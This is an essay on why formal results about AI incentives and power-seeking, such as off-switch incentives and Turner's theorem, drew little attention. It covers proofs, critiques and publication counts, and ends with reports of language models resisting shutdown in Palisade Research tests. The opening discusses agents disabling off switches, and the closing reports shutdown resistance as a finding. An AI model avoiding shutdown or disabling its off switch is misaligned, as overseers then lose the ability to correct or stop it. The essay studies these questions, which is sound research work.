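Suppose a robot scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone presses its off switch before it finishes. If the switch works, pressing it stops the robot. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected score of 0.7 and disabling it gives 1, so the optimal policy is to disable it.

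Everitt and colleagues define the incentive through a hypothetical. Keep the decision the robot actually made, but put the switch in the state that some other decision, d, would have left it in. The robot has an instrumental control incentive over the switch if, under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Here X is the variable in question, X_d is the value it would take after decision d, and U(X_d) is the utility when X has that value and nothing else changes. Both averages take account of what the agent observed before deciding. For the robot, E[U] is 1. If d is leaving the switch alone, the switch works and E[U(X_d)] is 0.7. The incentive exists because these two averages differ.

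The designers could remove the arrow from the switch to the task by scoring the robot on the work that a separate model predicts it would finish if nobody pressed anything. Its score is then 1 whether or not the switch works, so both averages equal 1 and the robot has no incentive to disable the switch. But disabling the switch doesn't lower its score either, so the designers still have to worry about accidental damage.

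The theorem covers every diagram with a single decision. Such a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path, a route that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. This test is sound, which means that if there is no such path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. It is also complete, which means that if there is a path, at least one choice of numbers produces it.

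The soundness proof takes a few lines. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, the decision cannot affect the variable. If no path leads from the variable to the utility, the variable cannot affect the utility. In either case, E[U(X_d)] equals E[U].

To prove completeness, Everitt and his co-authors construct an example in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and all the others are 0. The utility then equals the decision, which can be 0 or 1, so the best decision is 1. Giving X the value it would have had after decision 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0, so the incentive exists.

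A reader could have guessed the path test from the robot example. The soundness proof shows that a designer can rule out an incentive without knowing how likely a press is, or any other number. The completeness proof shows that no test based on the arrows alone can rule out more. Showing that a variable on a path is harmless therefore requires facts about the numbers, for instance that nobody ever presses the switch.

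The proof also does not establish the direction of the incentive. With the copying numbers, the robot finishes the task only if the switch works, so it has an incentive to protect the switch.

Other parts of *Agent Incentives* are harder. Response incentives matter if designers want a system to react to its off button, but testing for them first requires deleting every observation that cannot help the agent. The proof that this test is complete takes more than a page of cases. A reader who only wants the path test can skip all of that. The first version of the theory, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), already explained its test in one sentence: changing a variable can affect the agent's utility only if a path leads from the variable to the utility.

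### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is far more demanding to read. The October 2021 preprint has 44 pages including appendices, 12 of them main text, and the January 2023 version has 22 numbered definitions before its main theorem.

A small example shows the central idea. An agent can end up in one of three final states, which are shutdown and two others, A and B, that it can reach only by staying on. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six orders. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. Swapping shutdown's reward with A's turns each order where shutdown is optimal into a different order where staying on is optimal, so shutdown can't be the best choice in more than half of the orders.

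Most of the definitions extend this argument to other finite Markov decision processes. An agent may circle forever among several states instead of stopping in one, so Turner and colleagues replace final states with recurrent state distributions, which record how often the agent visits each state in the long run. The swap becomes a permutation of states, and the theorem requires one set of these distributions to contain an exact copy of another. "Most" means most of the ways to reassign a reward function's values among states, just as the example counts orders.

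They also need a measure of power:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The average runs over many reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

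### The 2021 thread

In 2021 a forum reader who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper, including discussions and earlier versions, posted a long criticism of it. The reader counted about 19 nontrivial definitions and complained that they were complicated and built on one another, and that the theorems were just as complicated. The more serious objection was that the paper did not give a reasonably simple description of the environments its main claim covered, or argue that those environments mattered.

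The reader illustrated the difficulty with a one-way street. The agent can stay where it is or move on, but it can never go back, and the last position amounts to shutdown. From most positions, moving on is optimal for most reward functions, even though staying put keeps more options open. The reader wanted to know which condition of the theorem this example violated.

Turner answered that under most reward functions the agent would still stop before the last position, as the paper claimed. He gave a general rule that was missing from the paper and agreed that the omission needed fixing. Under this rule, if two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, agents tend to choose the action with the larger set. He rejected most of the other criticisms. He thought he had already hedged his claims more carefully than most authors do, and he compared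 the theory to a hammer he knew was useful because he used it regularly. Another participant agreed that the paper never formally stated the class of environments, but thought the class was easy to describe and quite intuitive.

The critic then raised a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. The final screen includes the ghosts' positions, so an agent that stays alive can't be certain of reaching any particular screen. Being eaten at once leads to one screen for certain. The theorem does not apply because no strategy of staying alive gives an exact copy of that outcome.

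The thread probably improved the paper. The critic had disputed a passage about a robot in a room with a vase, and Turner conceded that he should have claimed that most agents will not break the vase immediately. The January 2023 version includes the word "immediately" in that passage. It also explains the rule about separate sets of outcomes as a fork in the road, and warns that irregular randomness can make the theorem's conditions hard to meet.

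The thread is the best evidence that the mathematics put readers off. A specialist studied the paper for 40 hours and was still unsure which environments it covered, so a researcher with only an afternoon had little chance of working that out. The exposition was part of the problem, though, since a few sentences in a later version answered some of the questions.

### Whether the easier results travelled further

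Judging by the public record, the path test had less uptake than the power-seeking theorem, although its mathematics is easier. If difficult mathematics had kept people away, the reverse should have happened. All of Turner's tagged forum posts on power-seeking scored higher than the diagram group's post on incentives. People outside his group wrote software for studying the theorem and restated it in more abstract terms, and Krakovna and Kramar studied its central question for trained agents.

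The people who use the path test are mostly those who devised it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same test applies to intention, because an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. But Everitt co-wrote that paper, so it isn't strictly uptake by others. The diagrams are still in use, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. This is a looser kind of use than relying on a theorem, since the diagrams are also a convenient notation.

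In one case, researchers missed a result for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. Everitt and his co-authors proved the completeness of another test, which identifies the variables an agent would benefit from observing. They report that the causality researcher Elias Bareinboim and his co-authors independently discovered the same result in two 2020 papers, after the 2019 preprint was online. These researchers could prove the theorem themselves, so they could certainly have followed the preprint.

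Holtman's papers are a closer test of whether difficult mathematics limited attention, because they share an author and a subject. His dense 2019 paper and its two more accessible follow-ups were all neglected, so poor readability can't be the whole explanation.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* has almost no mathematics, and the discussion that followed it fits the idea that proofs are a barrier. But the paper's subject and MIRI's support may explain that discussion just as well.

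The harder theorem most likely got more attention because of its title. Anyone can repeat that optimal policies tend to seek power without having read a definition. The critic in the 2021 thread worried about this, and thought that a prominent sceptic of AI risk had taken an early version as a formal proof that most goals lead to the same dangerous subgoals. Turner replied that he had since spoken to the sceptic about the newer results and their limits. The mathematics was therefore more of a barrier to checking or extending the paper than to citing it.

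### Talks, posts and software

Turner explained the theorem without symbols on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research hosted by Daniel Filan. In one of his examples, a person needs a lift to the shops and can phone a friend either to ask for one or to say "I hate you". After the insult the person can still do everything except get the lift, so asking politely keeps more options open. A second podcast covered the paper in the episode *TASP Ep 3 Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

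The spoken version also exposed a weakness quickly. Filan asked what would happen if Pac-Man showed the same "game over" screen however the game ended. Turner said that agents maximising long-run average reward would then have no general preference for staying alive, because there would be only one place to end up. He agreed with Filan that such agents were a poor model of what to expect in that case.

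Filan also asked whether the paper had changed anyone's mind about AI risk. Turner thought a handful of people had shifted significantly, but nobody had gone from 0 to 100. He said persuading alignment researchers was not the main purpose, since most of them already agreed with the conclusion. They therefore had little reason to work through the proof, even if they could.

The diagram group's plain-language post of 2023 drew no comments. The group's software, PyCID, came earlier. James Fox, Lewis Hammond, Everitt and two co-authors presented it in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), with a notebook that takes users through an example. A user lists the variables, arrows and probabilities, and the library draws the diagram and does the calculations. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* describes PyCID's functions for computing a single agent's incentives and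 recommends the library as a testbed for future research.

PyCID does the algebra for its users, but the path test requires hardly any, since anyone can trace the arrows by eye. The difficult step is deciding which variables and arrows describe a real system, and the user has to do that before the software can help. Edouard Harris's software for the power-seeking theorem saved its users much more work, but its announcement also drew little attention. Better tools do not seem to have brought either result much more attention.

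### What machine-learning researchers say they read

Researchers who run experiments had some interest in safety in general. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, a strong majority of whom thought the field should prioritise safety research. But few of them may have known much about it. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Such people had probably never opened one of the counted papers, so the proofs could not have been what put them off.

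For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings to randomly chosen authors from three large machine-learning conferences. About 28 people rated each reading. They preferred readings that were more technical and less philosophical, and those written for a machine-learning audience, usually by machine-learning researchers. Technical content in itself does not seem to put these readers off.

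The sample is small, and "technical" here probably means familiar discussion of training and models, not theorems. Gates and Burns also chose mostly short readings. One commenter doubted that many participants had spent the hour or more needed to read the longest, a report by Joseph Carlsmith. If the commenter was right, the same people would have been unlikely to read a 44-page preprint, whatever its level of mathematics.

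### Whether the papers offered anything to run

The results may also have given experimenters no method to try, benchmark to beat, or quantity to measure. The path test gives only a yes-or-no answer. The power-seeking theorem compares sets of long-run outcomes across all the rearrangements of a reward function, which nobody can list for a large environment.

By contrast, Turner's earlier paper with two co-authors, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a penalty that reduces an agent's reward whenever an action changes its ability to achieve a range of other, randomly chosen goals. In one experiment, an agent can reach its target quickly by pushing a box permanently into a corner, or it can take a slightly longer route that avoids this. The penalty favours the longer route. Turner told Filan that a follow-up study in larger environments needed only one such goal,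 and that the penalised agent sometimes did better at its original task than an agent without the penalty.

Experimenters could run this method, and at least one researcher tried to break it. Filan described a test case from a paper by Victoria Krakovna in which an agent opens a door to leave a house, and wind will wreck the inside unless the agent closes the door. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, so the agent has no reason to prevent the damage and would be penalised for closing the door. Turner said he wrote the power-seeking paper, whose theory experimenters passed over, partly to find out why the penalty worked.

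Comparing citations among the counted papers would give a sharper test of the two explanations. *Path-Specific Objectives* and Langlois and Everitt's paper on overrides both give developers something to try. If a lack of things to try was the main obstacle, experimental papers should cite these two more often than *Agent Incentives*, even though their mathematics is no easier. If the proofs were the obstacle, experimental papers should cite *Agent Incentives* at least as often, because its path test is the simplest result of the three.

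## Whether optimal-policy results describe trained networks

A reader who could follow the proofs might still have ignored them, reasoning that nobody trains an optimal agent. This doubt applies most directly to the power-seeking theorem, which concerns only optimal policies. Alex Turner, its lead author, came to share the doubt and has argued it more forcefully than most outsiders.

### One ending against three

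Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or move to a junction, from which it can settle in one of three other end states, A, B or C. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best for a quarter of reward functions, and an agent that cares only about the long run goes to the junction for the other three quarters.

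The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the junction itself, and each is equally likely to be higher. If all the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the share of reward functions that favour the junction is

1/2 + γ/4,

where γ is the discount factor. The share is 62.5 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 72.5 per cent at γ = 0.9.

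Turner gave a similar example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the 2019 post that accompanied the first version of the paper. In a game of noughts and crosses with random rewards for the final positions, a player has six possible moves. Five end the game, and the sixth keeps five more final positions open. If the player cares enough about the future, the sixth move is best for half of all reward functions, and each of the others is best for a tenth.

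The version that Turner and colleagues published in 2021 counts rearrangements of fixed rewards instead, as in the earlier example with three end states. With four, shutdown gets the highest reward in six of the 24 orders, and an end state beyond the junction gets it in the other 18. The theorem extends the comparison to larger environments. Let D be one set of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach, such as A, B and C, and let D′ be another, such as shutdown. If swapping some pairs of states turns D′ into a part of D, then for every reward function R

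(rearrangements of R that favour D) ≥ (rearrangements of R that favour D′).

The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and a policy that maximises average reward over unlimited time. Any other outcomes worth choosing must have no states in common with D or D′. The inequality guarantees only that at least as many rearrangements favour D as favour D′, so it does not give the factor of three in the example.

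A corollary covers shutdown. For most rearrangements, an optimal agent does not settle in any one particular end state. A robot idling in the middle of a room can leave later, so the corollary implies only that most optimal robots will not stay there forever. A robot cannot leave the shutdown state, so most optimal robots must avoid it altogether.

Even in theory, though, the move that gains more power is not always the best one. In an example from the paper's appendix, one move keeps three end states within reach, and another keeps only two of them. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the first move has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the first is a detour unless the third end state is the best.

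### One network instead of many reward functions

A developer normally trains one network on one reward function. Using the theorem to predict that network's behaviour requires assuming that the network acts as if it were maximising some reward function, and that all rearrangements of that function are about equally likely.

Training may not produce a network that maximises anything. Gradient descent adjusts the network according to the rewards it receives, so a reward it never receives has no effect. Suppose B has the highest reward, but the untrained network chooses the junction in only 1 per cent of attempts, and training lasts for 100 attempts. The network then has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never trying the junction, and a higher one if each reward for shutting down makes the junction less likely next time. In those runs, training produces a network that nearly always shuts down,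 although the optimal policy is to stay on. Longer training would solve the problem in a world with four end states, but not necessarily in one where the best outcome requires thousands of correct moves in a row.

The assumption that all rearrangements are about equally likely is also doubtful, because developers choose reward functions deliberately. If they give shutdown the highest reward whenever someone presses the button, their reward function is one of the six orders that favour shutdown, and the other 18 do not affect the result. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their use of "most" gives every rearrangement equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that it might still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

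### The doubts, 2021 to 2026

The 2021 paper already raised most of these doubts. Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents in many real tasks can't observe the full state, and that the results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. In an appendix, they suggested measuring the power of an agent that cannot find the best policy by the best policy it knows about. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery numbers, but it would be odd to say that this gives a person the power to win. Under this measure, a state that gives an optimal agent more power than another state can give a limited agent less, if its valuable outcomes are too hard to find.

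Turner had also begun to doubt the underlying model of goals. On AXRP (2021), he said that maximising an objective may not be a good description of people and their goals. If so, it may not describe trained networks well either.

In a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reward changes a network's parameters during training, and so affects how it behaves in new situations, but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in situations unlike those it was trained on. Turner and Tadepalli summarise this argument in a footnote to their paper. It applies especially to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly to make rewarded actions more likely. It is weaker for a chess engine that searches through possible moves and picks the one with the best score, since such a program is designed to maximise that score.

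Joseph Carlsmith accepted part of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He agreed that a network trained by reinforcement learning need not have reward as its goal. But he thought it natural to expect goals close to reward, because such goals lead to highly rewarded behaviour, especially in a system that understands its situation. He also distinguished reward within a training episode, which is all that training directly favours, from reward over all time. The corollary about shutdown concerns agents that maximise reward over unlimited time, so it might not apply even to a network that sought reward.

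In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of his 2019 post, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and that it could harm the intuitions of readers who had not absorbed his 2022 argument. He recommended his paper with Tadepalli as a more realistic treatment and added disclaimers about reward to the preprint of the 2021 paper. He still considered the theorem correct, but no longer thought it described the systems that alignment researchers worry about.

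*What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), raised five challenges to theorems of this kind, two of which concern how people build and train systems. He argued that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so they show at most that designers need to exercise some judgment. He also objected that the theorems assume agents clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which cannot represent the reasons not to.

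Thorstad's other challenges would remain even if trained networks were optimal. The theorems show that agents keep options open or avoid shutdown, but an argument for catastrophe needs agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad finds money useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems also leave out the moral understanding that existing models already display, and some of the threats they identify may have simple technical fixes. Turner and colleagues had not closed the first of these gaps, since they only conjectured that optimal agents gather resources at others' expense.

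Thorstad (2026) illustrates one such fix in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states in the junction example, it contains the best of the 12 end states for three quarters of reward functions. By the same counting argument, most agents would then choose to go there and stay.

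According to Thorstad, defenders of the theorem then face a choice. If they accept the conclusion, developers can remove the threat by giving agents a Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see the nine states as nearly the same and value them alike, they give up the counting argument, because the original conclusion also depended on how many states each option contained. The objection is strong because a real network does not come with an agreed list of states. Someone has to decide what counts as a separate outcome, and the share that favours staying on changes with that decision.

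Thorstad also argues that we learn little about a particular agent by rearranging a reward function, because the agent acts on the values it has. The best case he can make for the theorem is that an agent with shutdown-seeking values has them by luck, since slightly different training could easily have given it others. But the theorem does not establish this claim about how training works.

Turner returned to the subject in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, posted in January 2026. Responding to people who hold that danger lies in the space of possible plans, whatever the system is like, he argued that the world determines which plans would work, but the system's way of choosing determines which one it picks. Suppose the plan most likely to succeed is dangerous and works 90 per cent of the time, while the best safe plan works 70 per cent. The 20-point difference is a fact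 about the world, but whether a system gives it up for safety depends on its goals, habits and methods of search, which Turner calls its psychology. He argued that any prediction of danger needs assumptions about how the system decides, but he did not claim that advanced AI is safe.

One commenter answered with an analogy to gas in two connected containers. Someone who closes the door between them will not trap 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles put that many there. A fast enough device could do it in principle, but the count of arrangements is still a good first explanation of why an ordinary person fails. The commenter left open whether AI systems resemble the gas. The analogy holds only if training does little to favour some plans over others, and developers spend much of their effort making it favour some.

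### Two replies and what they assume

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner described the work on retargetability as extending the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner and Tadepalli treat decision-making as a procedure that turns a setting, such as a utility function or a training reward function, into behaviour. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can switch its choice from the first set to the second. If n distinct rearrangements do this for every setting that favours the first set, then at least n times as many settings favour the second.

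The procedure does not have to be optimal. Suppose that training on the four end states gives a network that reaches the best-rewarded one 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. In the six reward orders where shutdown ranks highest, the network probably shuts down. In the other 18, it stays on 90 per cent of the time. Orders in which it is more likely to stay on therefore outnumber those in which it is more likely to shut down by 3 to 1, the same ratio as for an optimal agent. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that ends in shutdown whatever the rewards are, because rearranging the rewards does not change its behaviour.

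Turner and Tadepalli used the video game Montezuma's Revenge to show that learning algorithms differ in how retargetable they are, meaning how much changing the reward can change what they learn to do. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learns to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they considered, so switching between those functions cannot redirect it to another room. An algorithm that explores three more rooms can learn to fetch a sword from one of them. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. They speculated that better algorithms are more retargetable, because a useful training method has to work for many tasks.

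Turner and Tadepalli's result partly closes the gap between the theorem and a trained network. It treats the reward function as an input to training, so it does not require the network to maximise reward, and Turner's 2022 argument is much weaker against it. But someone still has to show that a real training procedure responds to rearrangements in the required way. Turner and Tadepalli argued this only semi-formally for the game and called their extension to real-world agents speculation. They also listed cases where the result is not worrying or does not apply, such as a system aligned with human interests. The result also gives every rearrangement equal weight, so Thorstad's objections about designers and about counting states still apply.

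Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 argument starts from the rewards that a network actually received in training. Many goals are consistent with those rewards, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that the network learns one of them. Thorstad describes a game in which an agent trained to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys, because the training rewards could not fully separate the two goals. When keys became plentiful, the agent gathered them and ignored the chests. Krakovna and Kramar prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent with a goal consistent with its training rewards is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

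The junction illustrates the reasoning, though it is simpler than their model. Suppose the network never visited A, B or C in training, so any values for them between 0 and 1 fit its experience equally well. If training gave shutdown a value of 0.5, there is a 12.5 per cent chance (0.5³) that all three unvisited states are worth less than shutdown, so the network stays on in 87.5 per cent of cases. If developers trained a value of 0.9 for shutdown, the network would stay on in only 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³).

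| Version of the example | Cases in which the agent stays on |
|---|---|
| Four end states, agent cares only about the long run | 75% |
| Four end states, agent looks one step ahead | 50% |
| Shutdown replaced by nine harmless states | 25% |
| Shutdown worth 0.5, other end states never visited | 87.5% |
| Shutdown worth 0.9, other end states never visited | 27% |

The counting argument gives a figure between a quarter and seven eighths, depending on the assumptions about the states and the training. Krakovna and Kramar's result is closer to practice than the original theorem because it takes training into account, but it assumes that the network has a goal and acts on it, and that goals which fit the training equally well are about equally likely. Training methods favour some solutions over others, which could make harmless goals much more or much less likely than a count suggests. When the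 paper appeared on LessWrong, Turner objected that it described the network as learning and optimising a reward function, which he thought does not happen in practice. The reply was that reward functions were not the best way to refer to goals, but that the paper kept them because it built on his theorem. Turner agreed that this was largely his own fault.

### Whether doubt kept readers away

Published criticism came too late to cause the low uptake in the first years, though it may have discouraged people later. Seven of the nine counted papers were public by February 2021, before Turner had published any of these objections, and Thorstad's came more than a year after the last of the nine. Unpublished doubts could have discouraged people earlier, since anyone who trains networks knows that they are rarely optimal, and the authors had said so in the paper.

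If doubts about optimality had driven readers away, the 2021 paper should have lost more of them than the sequel, which dropped the assumption. Forum scores give this some support, since Turner's announcement of the sequel scored far higher than his 2020 post on the original theorems, although the site had grown in between. Outside the forum, researchers seem to have kept using the original result. Thorstad discusses the 2021 model in detail and mentions the sequel only as one of several works that build on it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, includes the 2021 theorem and Krakovna and Kramar's result in its formal evidence for power-seeking. It also cites Turner's objection that trained policies do not optimise reward, and leaves open whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable, a question others have approached through experiments on language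 models. Here the doubt changed how later researchers described the theorem but did not stop them from citing it.

People rarely explain why they skip a paper, so there is little direct evidence about non-readers. The clearest case is a reader in the 2022 contest thread who stopped partway through Holtman's 2019 paper and thought the hard part was how training shapes a model. The 2021 critic of the power-seeking paper complained mainly about its definitions. OpenAI's view that language models are not agents and Anthropic's preference for experiments are close to the contest reader's doubt, but neither company mentioned the theorems, so it is unclear whether anyone there had considered and rejected them.

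The causal-diagram papers face a version of the same problem. Their incentives describe optimal policies, so finding one shows that the best policy would gain from influencing a variable, not that a trained network would do it. A network that has learned a crude habit could also manipulate a user's opinions even when the diagram contains no incentive to do so. The objections to counting, including Thorstad's Dreamland and his complaint about ignoring designers, do not apply here because these papers take the objective as given instead of comparing rearrangements of it.

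The diagram papers drew less interest than the power-seeking theorem, at least on the forums, although doubts about whether optimal-policy results describe trained networks should have put off fewer of their readers. This suggests that the doubts did not determine what people read. None of the laboratories' plans cites Langlois and Everitt's paper, which should have appealed especially to sceptics because it studies particular training algorithms.

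## Language models as a rival for attention

The remaining explanation is that researchers began studying different systems. In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could write essays and answer questions, although it was trained only to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. On this account, AI safety researchers then turned to language models, and theorems about reward-maximising agents in simulated worlds came to seem irrelevant.

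The models in the counted papers fit early chatbots poorly. Those papers concern an agent that makes decisions, some of which lead to shutdown while others keep it running. An early chatbot answered a question and the exchange ended, whatever the answer was. If each whole answer is treated as one action in a Markov decision process, every action leads directly to the terminal state, so the system cannot avoid it. Training on human feedback did use a reward, but the reward came after a single answer.

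Attention could have shifted from formal work to language models in two ways. Researchers may have left formal work to study language models, in which case there should be fewer formal papers, and their usual authors should have published on other subjects. Or formal work may have continued at its old pace while newcomers joined other kinds of research, so that only its share fell.

### Before and after GPT-3

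Some of the inattention came before GPT-3, so GPT-3 can't have caused it. In 2016, MIRI had three people spread over eight problems, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left out shutdown incentives. Four of the nine counted papers were public before GPT-3, and Holtman's 2019 paper had received little notice in the nine months before GPT-3's release. Researchers kept working on the subject after GPT-3, posting three of the nine papers in February 2021 and two in 2022.

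Yearly figures in Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* seem to support a departure. They found 73 technical papers for 2019 from 17 organisations with a declared interest in safety, including DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. For 2020, the year GPT-3 was released, they found 50, a fall of almost a third. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

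| What Riedel and Deibel counted | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Technical papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| Web items, such as blog posts | 125 | 161 |

The other two rows are evidence against a mass departure. Technical papers from outside the safety organisations (the second row minus the first) rose from 19 to 32, though the database covered outsiders less thoroughly. Web items rose too, but a typical post contains less research than a paper, and the compilers chose which posts to include rather haphazardly.

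They also suspected that their 2020 list was incomplete, because organisations had not yet reported their latest papers and existing reviews missed work published after them. But an incomplete list should also have lowered the count of governance and strategy papers, which did not fall. The pandemic was another possible cause, though it too should have lowered that count. MIRI's publishing policy accounts for a little of the drop. Apart from blog posts, the only 2020 papers from MIRI in the database were ones it had released as preprints years earlier.

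The count is a poor test of the language-model explanation for two reasons. Most of the missing items were conference papers, which are usually submitted months before publication, so many of the papers due to appear in 2020 had deadlines before GPT-3 existed. The technical safety category also covers corrigibility and agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents) along with robustness and experiments on trained models, so a researcher who switched from proving theorems to studying language models would have stayed in the same category.

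### What the growing field worked on

A newer count covers every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine-learning conferences, from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers in the safety class and divided those into 17 subjects. The figures for 2026 do not yet include NeurIPS.

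| Conference year | Papers on safety | Papers on any subject | Safety as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1 |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3 |

These conferences had only nine safety papers in 2019, so there was little attention for language models to take away. The share of safety papers changed little in the two years after GPT-3. It rose sharply in 2024, the first full year in which authors could plan, write and publish work prompted by ChatGPT. A keyword search of preprints shows growth at a similar time, with 351 safety papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023 and 2,191 in 2024. If the volume of other work crowded out the theorems, it did so after all nine papers containing them were public.

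Interpretability is the largest of the 17 subjects, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness with 298 and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) with 286. There is no heading for shutdown or incentives, and the nearest one, agent foundations, has 27 papers, or 1.2 per cent. Even if all 27 appeared after 2022, they would be only 1.2 per cent of the 2,214 safety papers from that period.

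These figures understate the amount of formal work. Of the nine counted papers, only Turner's two appeared at these conferences. Three others were at AAAI, one was at a workshop and three remained preprints, so the figures could not include them. The classifier also used only titles and abstracts, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring fields is unclear. But the order of subjects over time is still informative. Adversarial robustness, which developed around image classifiers, was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. So language models were not yet the main competition for attention at these conferences when most of the counted papers came out.

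A September 2025 estimate put the number of people working full-time on technical safety at about 600, up from about 300 in 2022. One person compiled it from searches and organisations' websites, often guessing, and several commenters thought it missed many academics. It lists three active organisations working on agent foundations, with eight people in total, compared with about 80 people at organisations labelled "LLM safety" (for large language models) and about 120 at those labelled interpretability. The list omits the Causal Incentives Working Group, probably because its members have other employers.

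The same list shows signs of researchers leaving formal work. MIRI's ten-person agent foundations team closed in 2024, but MIRI's leaders were turning to policy, not to language models. A clearer sign of a move to language models is that the MIT group led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of *The Off-Switch Game*, is listed under LLM safety.

The evidence supports dilution better than departure. The Causal Incentives Working Group's output held up for three years after GPT-3. The group published five papers in 2021, equal to about a sixth of the number of safety papers at the three conferences, and six in 2023, equal to about a seventeenth. These ratios give only a sense of scale, because the group published some of its work elsewhere. Its output fell to two papers in 2024, when the field grew fastest. That drop is consistent with departure, but it covers only one year.

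The newcomers also came mostly from outside the community that had posed the shutdown problem. In 2019, five of the nine conference papers on safety (56 per cent) had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. By 2026 the figure was 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the compilers could check (16 per cent). A newcomer who learned about safety from work on chatbots would have had little reason to read a theorem presented at AAAI.

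### When language models became agents

If interest fell because of the type of model, it should have returned once language models began to act as agents, running commands and using software over many steps. Such a model can interfere with a shutdown, so the situation the theorems describe arises again.

Interest in shutdown returned before researchers began testing agents. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) includes a short history of shutdown tests that begins with questionnaires by Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2023. Larger models more often expressed a preference for preserving their goals, and models with more training on human feedback more often expressed a preference for avoiding shutdown. However, a model that says it would resist shutdown may not do so when it has the means.

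The best-known test of behaviour comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen leading models mathematics problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

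In this condition nobody had told the models to accept a shutdown, and they had a task to finish. When Schlatter and his colleagues added a request to comply to the prompt, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Adding that the model should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task left Grok 4 at 67 per cent. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt stated that the instruction took priority over every other one.

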